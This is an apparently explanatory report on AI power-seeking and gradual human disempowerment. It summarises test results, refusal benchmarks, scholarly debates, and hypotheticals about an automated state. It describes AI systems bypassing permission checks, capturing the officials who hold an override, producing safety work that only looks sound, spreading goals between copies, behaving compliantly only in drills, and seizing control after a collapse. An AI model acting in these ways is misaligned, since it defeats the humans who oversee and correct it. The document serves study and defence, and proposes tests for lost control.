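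Azarm and colleagues tried to keep models from recognising the test by making the simulated computer realistic, and they checked the models' reasoning for signs of recognition. This check misses any recognition that a model doesn't write down. Monitoring real use is better in this respect because the situations are real, but it counts only the incidents that the monitor detects. Models in real use also rarely have a chance to gain a lot of power easily, which is the case that matters most.

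### Why a low rate can still matter

The unit matters a lot when comparing rates. Anthropic's 0.01% limit applies to single responses, and an agent may produce hundreds of responses in one task. If a task took 200 responses and incidents occurred independently at that rate, about 2% of tasks would contain at least one. That is no lower than the average rate in *SysAdmin*, although the two studies counted different things.

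Heavy use can also make rare incidents frequent. At Anthropic's limit, a service that produces 100 million responses a day could have up to 10,000 incidents daily. The models in *SysAdmin* sought power in 1.4% of tasks on average. If each task carried that same independent risk, an agent would have about a 13% chance of seeking power at least once in ten tasks and a 76% chance in a hundred.

These incidents matter more when their effects last. An agent that starts on the wrong task causes a small nuisance, even if ten thousand agents do it, but if even a few leave behind a login key that nobody removes, the access accumulates. Copies of one model are also likely to fail in the same circumstances, so incidents may cluster. An incident rate alone doesn't show whether access is accumulating or incidents are clustering, and most tests so far have been too short to measure either. The longest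 runs in *SysAdmin* covered only ten tasks.

### Helping someone else gain power

A model can also shift power without gaining any for itself, by helping its user gain power. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 24 models, half from US developers and half from Chinese ones, refused requests for such help. The requests covered areas such as wealth, rank and legal standing, and did not specify any method, so a model could not refuse because the method was wrong.

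| What the user wants | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| To reduce someone else's power without gaining any | 14.5% |
| To gain power by taking it from someone else | 23.6% |
| Something unrelated to power that models often refuse | 20.3% |

Every model refused most often when the user wanted to take power from someone else and least often when nobody would lose power. For requests to take power, the average refusal rate rose from 13.8% when the target was one person to 41.3% when it was a whole society. Average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35% across models, so a user refused by one model can easily find another that will help.

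Martorell and colleagues also rewrote the requests to come from an AI agent, which roughly doubled the odds of refusal for requests about power. For example, a refusal rate of 20% would rise to about 35%. The odds also rose for unrelated requests, but by less. So models are somewhat more likely to refuse to help other AI systems gain power, which would make it harder for one system to recruit another.

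These figures come from single replies with the models' reasoning switched off, and an automated judge decided which replies counted as refusals. Refusing is not always the better answer, since taking power from someone can be legitimate, as when a candidate defeats an incumbent. Scoring well in *SysAdmin*, where a model can bypass a permission check to finish its own work, does not guarantee that the model will refuse to help a user take control of an institution, or vice versa.

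## From growing influence to gradual loss of human control

The case that a whole society could gradually lose control of its AI systems rests on arguments about institutions, because no experiment can show how this might happen. In the best-known of these arguments, made in 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues named the outcome "gradual disempowerment", a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture without a sudden takeover.

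### Why institutions might stop serving people

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by an organisation that gives career advice, summarises the argument roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems serve human interests on the whole, despite wars, pollution and other failures.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work and thought.
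3. AI could take over much of that work and thought. A system that needs people less will tend to serve them less.
4. A loss of influence in one area makes losses in the others more likely. Rich companies already sway governments, for example.
5. People may never regain their influence, and in the extreme case humanity could die out.

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit argues that to the extent civilisation serves people, it does so mainly because their work and thought are so useful to it.

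States that depend on oil revenue offer some evidence. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) points to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments depend little on their citizens' labour and so have less reason to look after them. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies might be in the same position. But the paper goes too far in saying that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. Citizens seem to lose influence when their government doesn't depend on their work, but they don't always lose all of it.

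On this argument, humans could gradually lose control even if AI systems follow instructions throughout and never seek power. The people who adopt the systems do well at first. For example, a financial firm with AI traders makes more money than its rivals, so the rivals buy AI traders too. Later, a company's board overrules its AI system, and the share price falls because the system had the better strategy. Officials no longer understand a public service well enough to change it. Media companies use AI to make more addictive content, which changes what people want and eventually how they vote.

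Competition drives most of these steps. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes companies that replace human managers with AI because refusing would put them at an immediate economic disadvantage. Once AI sets the pace of business, they need more AI to keep up. Sharma and colleagues expect an earlier stage, in which people with AI assistants outcompete people without them. If those assistants distort their users' values, important work could drift away from what people care about well before AI does that work alone.

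Opinions differ widely on how likely a gradual loss of human control is. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats it as the baseline outcome even if developers succeed in aligning AI with its users. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain about the likelihood.

### Would the owners keep control?

Tom Davidson, who also studies how AI could help small groups stage coups, made the most detailed objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In his view, the economic argument shows that people would stop earning wages, but not that they would stop owning things. If AI systems earn no wages either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50%. People with money would also decide which films and ideas sell, whether people or AI systems make them. Davidson therefore expects a small number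 of owners, executives and officials to end up with most of the power, which would be bad for everyone else but would still leave humans in control.

Kulveit replied that ownership on paper may bring little control. Britain's tax authority collects money in the name of His Majesty, but the king now has almost no say in what the taxes are or how they are spent, while medieval kings had a large say in both. Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, similarly told Robert Wiblin in an interview that people might formally own an economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's while producing nothing and deciding nothing. It was not clear, he said, that anyone would go on respecting their claim. He added that this was far from certain to happen.

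A commenter on Davidson's essay pointed out that kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, Parliament's supporters overthrew James II, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining power peacefully because they had seen what happened to these kings. On this reading, the history of monarchy is closer to a violent AI takeover in a few countries, followed by surrender elsewhere. Monarchy shows that a title can outlast the power that went with it, but it gives little reason to think rulers would lose that power without a fight.

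### Whom the systems would serve

Davidson's main objection is that, if developers had solved alignment, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful and extremely capable advisers to warn them that they were about to lose control. Davidson does not see why they would let it happen, and guesses that universal disempowerment despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misalignment or an extreme concentration of power.

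Kulveit answered that a person at the head of a large institution is often more its servant than its master. If a government's AI systems served the state as an institution, officials would approve whatever the systems produced, and no human would hold much real power. If the systems instead served one person, such as the president, the republic would become a personal dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials would not foresee the loss of human power in the first case and change the systems' goals, or why a system that served the state would not pursue the state's stated purposes, which include protecting its people.

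Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit uses it to mean AI that does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Such a system could help a government keep a bad policy if the government insisted. Davidson expects the same system to give honest warnings and people to act on them. Both assumptions could fail, since OpenAI's users rewarded a version of GPT-4o that told them what they wanted to hear.

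Davidson also doubts that handing decisions to AI is always a loss, because people are often selfish and incompetent and an aligned system might govern better. 80,000 Hours agrees that some such futures could look like a utopia, but it worries that people could hand over control unintentionally and in a way few of them would endorse.

A gradual problem also leaves time to respond. Davidson expects developers to use millions of AI systems for alignment research in that time. Either those systems are aligned well enough to make progress, so their successors are better aligned, or they are so badly misaligned that the danger is an ordinary takeover. A situation in which AI is slightly misaligned but not hostile may therefore not last long.

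Davidson then tried to make the strongest case against this conclusion. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and people come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down future risks. Anyone who warns of trouble seems to be attacking other people's status. To stay in business, owners use systems that divert more than 99% of the value to ends that nobody cares about and return the rest to them. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than expected, though still not very likely. It depends on intense competition at almost every step.

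### Resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out conflict. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the loss of human control, but hardly any that slows it. People have often organised against new machines. Luddite textile workers in England broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws, so a single worldwide process of gradual disempowerment looks unlikely.

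This makes a smooth decline less plausible, but resistance may still fail. Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and expects people whose income depends on AI to form a bloc that defends it. Strikes also depend on employers needing the strikers. If Kulveit is right that people's usefulness protects them, resistance will be most effective early, when the need for it is hardest to see.

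### What remains without rivals

The gradual disempowerment argument combines a push to automate with the loss of human leverage that follows automation. In the single-developer case, the push is much weaker, because a government that keeps slower human procedures spends more on them but no rival overtakes it. The loss of leverage remains, because a state that no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to listen to them, whether or not it has rivals.

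A single well-meaning system might have its own reason to weaken human control. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers a system that aims at people's welfare and is certain of both its goal and its competence. Because people might override it when it tries to do something it expects to be good, it expects better results if they become less likely to use the override. Killing or impoverishing the population would defeat its goal, but making itself indispensable or winning over the few people who control the override would not.

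For example, suppose a country has ten million people, each with a welfare of 1 unit, and 100 officials hold the override. The system calculates that total welfare would rise by 1%, or 100,000 units, if those officials never used it. Even if capturing the officials destroyed all their welfare, the loss would be only 100 units. Sharing the override among more people would eliminate the net gain from capture only if at least 100,000 people held it.

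The result depends on adding up welfare in this way, on the harm staying with the captured officials, and most of all on the system's certainty. If the system expected officials to catch some of its mistakes, the override would have a value that no population size could make negligible. Clark acknowledges that researchers dispute how common such certainty is and have not tested whether systems are certain of their own competence. The argument shows that a good goal does not by itself protect human control, but not how often a real system would act this way.

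### A state that automates its ministries

A hypothetical state has no foreign rivals and owns the only advanced AI in the world. It automates its ministries because the AI systems are cheaper than its staff and make fewer mistakes. Ministers make 400 major decisions a year, and for each one a system now collects the evidence and drafts a recommendation.

The developers train the drafting system to maximise the share of its recommendations that ministers accept unchanged. This is a proxy for good advice, and it can fail when optimised because the system can raise its score by leaving out options that would start an argument, as well as by being right. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes officials who still sign off on policies while machine-run infrastructure determines which policies are feasible.

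*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes something similar in imperial China. Zhao Gao, a chancellor of the Qin dynasty, presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, and Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. After that, nobody dared to correct him. Under the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs who carried urgent military messages came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and eventually had more power than the chancellor. In both cases the emperor kept the formal right to decide.

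These intermediaries had ambitions, whereas the drafting system may have only a habit of producing acceptable drafts. The history supports the claim that whoever controls a ruler's information gains influence, but it does not show that software would use that influence as Zhao Gao did. Ministers could also protect themselves at this stage by reading the original evidence for some decisions or asking a separately trained system for a competing draft.

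Reliance makes such checks less common. In the first year, officials examine 100 of the 400 recommendations in detail and find almost nothing wrong, so they cut the number to ten. Suppose the system later gets worse, and each recommendation has a 5% chance of containing a serious error. The chance of finding no error would be about 0.6% with 100 checks, but about 60% with ten. The ministers would probably take the clean result as a reason to check even less. A law that fixed the number of checks would prevent this if the state kept enough people able to do them.

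Selection adds to the problem. The state runs 20 ministry systems and each year replaces the two that ministers overruled most often. A system may survive because its advice is good, or because so many other services depend on it that overruling it causes weeks of delay and ministers have learned not to try. After ten years, the surviving systems will probably be better but also harder to overrule, even if none of them ever sought influence. The state could avoid selecting for systems that are hard to overrule by testing how easily it can replace each one and counting difficulty as a fault.

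Citizens may notice the loss of control before ministers do. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how automated welfare offices could turn a conversation about who deserves help into a standoff. The administration defends its procedures, while citizens give up or resist in scattered ways. The system keeps running, but its legitimacy declines. In this scenario, a strike by welfare staff would no longer stop the system, because hardly any staff remain. Voters and courts can still intervene, but electing a new government helps only if it can change what the ministries do.

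Failures may also become harder for outsiders to see. Niu compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. This could be because efficient administrations deal with failures without publicising them, but it could equally be because they have fewer failures. Niu presents the comparison only as a test of plausibility.

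At each of these points, people could stop the process. Going back to human administration would cost money and make services worse for a while, but without rivals, no one would exploit the delay. The danger in this case comes from waiting, because every year the state has fewer trained officials, more services that depend on one another, and less information that has not passed through the AI systems.

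### Four routes from fitness-seeking

The process described so far does not require AI systems to have motives. Fitness-seekers, which are systems that want to be selected or want something close to the cause of selection, such as reward, pose further risks. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research describes four routes from fitness-seeking to human disempowerment, and warns that much of this speculation could be wrong.

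The most immediate danger is work that only looks good. A fitness-seeker tries to do well wherever someone might check, and safety research is hard to check. Research that makes AI more capable suffers less, because experiments soon show whether a model has improved. Developers could therefore use AI to build stronger systems while their safety plans only looked sound, which Mallen compares to a Potemkin village. In the imagined state, ministers might ask a system whether they could manage without it and receive a polished report that nobody had the skill to judge. If safety depends mainly on people having more time, though, AI whose work is too careless to speed up research may help by giving them some.

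Motives can also change during use. One copy might start to pursue an ambitious long-term goal, perhaps by chance, because someone gave it an enormous task, or because it had to keep covering up an earlier lie. It could then pass the goal on through memory files, messages or shared code. This has to happen only once, and if one copy in a million did so each day, a state that ran a million copies would expect about one case a day. A short warning to each copy might stop most of the spread, as with the mind viruses that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied. Mallen also recommends limiting the channels through which copies communicate and continuing to test their motives after release.

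It takes few resources to bribe an AI system that is easily satisfied. Another AI system, or a person who wanted power, could promise reward to every copy that helped. The promise would be credible if the plotters looked likely to win, since keeping it would use almost none of their resources. Developers can try to train systems to respond only to incentives that the developers themselves control.

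On the last route, a fitness-seeker takes power to secure the outcome it wants. Once taking control has become easy, even a system that wants only a high reward for its current task may decide that people are too unpredictable to rely on. Mallen shares some of the doubt that such a modest aim would lead a system to take over the world. The aim matters less if the developers already don't know what is happening behind the polished reports, because the system could then steer the project from within.

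A developer without rivals has a better chance of blocking these routes. Fitness-seekers usually misbehave visibly at first, and such a developer can stop and find out why. It can also divide work into small tasks so that each copy has less opportunity to seize anything, although this makes the work less efficient. The first route is the hardest to block, because the developer may see no sign that anything is wrong.

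### From slow erosion to sudden failure

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects the slow loss of control described in Part I to create the conditions for a faster failure. Early on, influence-seeking systems gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. They earn money for their owners and give sensible policy advice so that more people consult them. Occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources when officials try to shut it down.

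People will understand the general danger, but they may wait for a clear warning before acting, because prevention is expensive and they may not agree on how large the danger is. Christiano points out that quickly fixing every small failure could make this worse, because people may then never experience a medium-sized failure that frightens them into acting.

Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. Until then, influence-seeking systems gain the most influence by cooperating with people, but their incentives then shift towards controlling as much as possible after a collapse. Christiano expects the collapse to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, which puts others in situations unlike anything in their training, and those fail too, while frightened people make further mistakes.

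The danger depends on failures being linked. Suppose each of ten ministries has a 1% chance of a serious breakdown in any week. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance of all ten in the same week is one in 10²⁰. If all ten ministries run the same model, and a shared fault has a one in 10,000 chance of disabling them in any week, they will all break down together about once in two centuries. A state with a single developer avoids a race but is more likely to have this weakness. It could reduce the risk by maintaining several independently built systems and some services that work without AI.

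Linked failures can occur in ordinary software without any influence-seeking, but influence-seeking would make recovery much harder. For Christiano, the main difference is that capable systems would remain afterwards, still trying to keep their influence, and people could probably no longer remove them. This part of the story therefore depends on whether training produces such systems, which is uncertain.

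Christiano also describes a version without an open catastrophe. As the police, the bureaucracy and the army become more automated, leaders depend on systems they do not understand. A general might then give an order and find that it is not carried out. The government panics, but its response has to go through the same systems. The loss of control could even be legal, if AI systems had gained their influence through contracts, advice and persuasion.

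Leaders have always depended on others to carry out their orders, and soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on their own people. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* draws on research that explains whether coups succeed by what members of the armed forces expect one another to do. Leaders need the army's power but also fear it. Automation would make the army more capable, but its commanders would depend on the automated systems and their suppliers. Human soldiers who had kept their own weapons and communications could still break a deadlock, but a fully automated army would have no such soldiers.

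### Telling delegation from lost control

A minister who accepts every recommendation may have an excellent adviser or may have lost control of the ministry. For Sienicki and Sienicki, the worst case is permanent disempowerment, in which people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. Dependence alone does not meet this standard, nor does temporary delegation.

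People can lose control to AI in different ways. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a distinction by Bales between domination, where AI exercises power over people; incapacitation, where it undermines their ability to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, where it plays the main part in deciding humanity's future. The citizens of the imagined state could be rich, healthy and free from orders but have no say in where the state was heading. Measures of income or satisfaction would not reveal this loss.

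Better evidence comes from trying to use human authority. The table shows what investigators could look for in the automated state.

| Test | Harmless delegation | Lost control |
|---|---|---|
| A minister orders something the system advised against | The ministry does it | The ministry delays, reinterprets or ignores the order |
| Ministers look for other information | They find sources that the system cannot edit | Everything they find has passed through the system |
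| Staff run a service without the system | They manage, at a known cost | They cannot, or it takes longer every year |
| A citizen challenges a decision | An independent person can reverse it | The appeal goes back to the same system |

Niu proposes similar warning signs, including evidence nobody can audit, fewer options when decisions are made, and weaker ways to object. Changes over time are especially informative. If staff needed two weeks to take over the benefits office in the first year and nine months in the fifth, the state is losing its ability to reverse course, even if the system has never disobeyed.

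The tests have to involve real decisions, because a system that recognised a drill might comply only in drills. Even if the system doesn't behave differently when tested, the results provide little evidence about rare events. If ministries carried out 200 out of 200 unwelcome orders, the true failure rate for orders of that kind is probably below about 1.5%. That estimate doesn't cover an order to shut down the whole system, which a state can't safely rehearse unless it has kept another way to operate during the shutdown.
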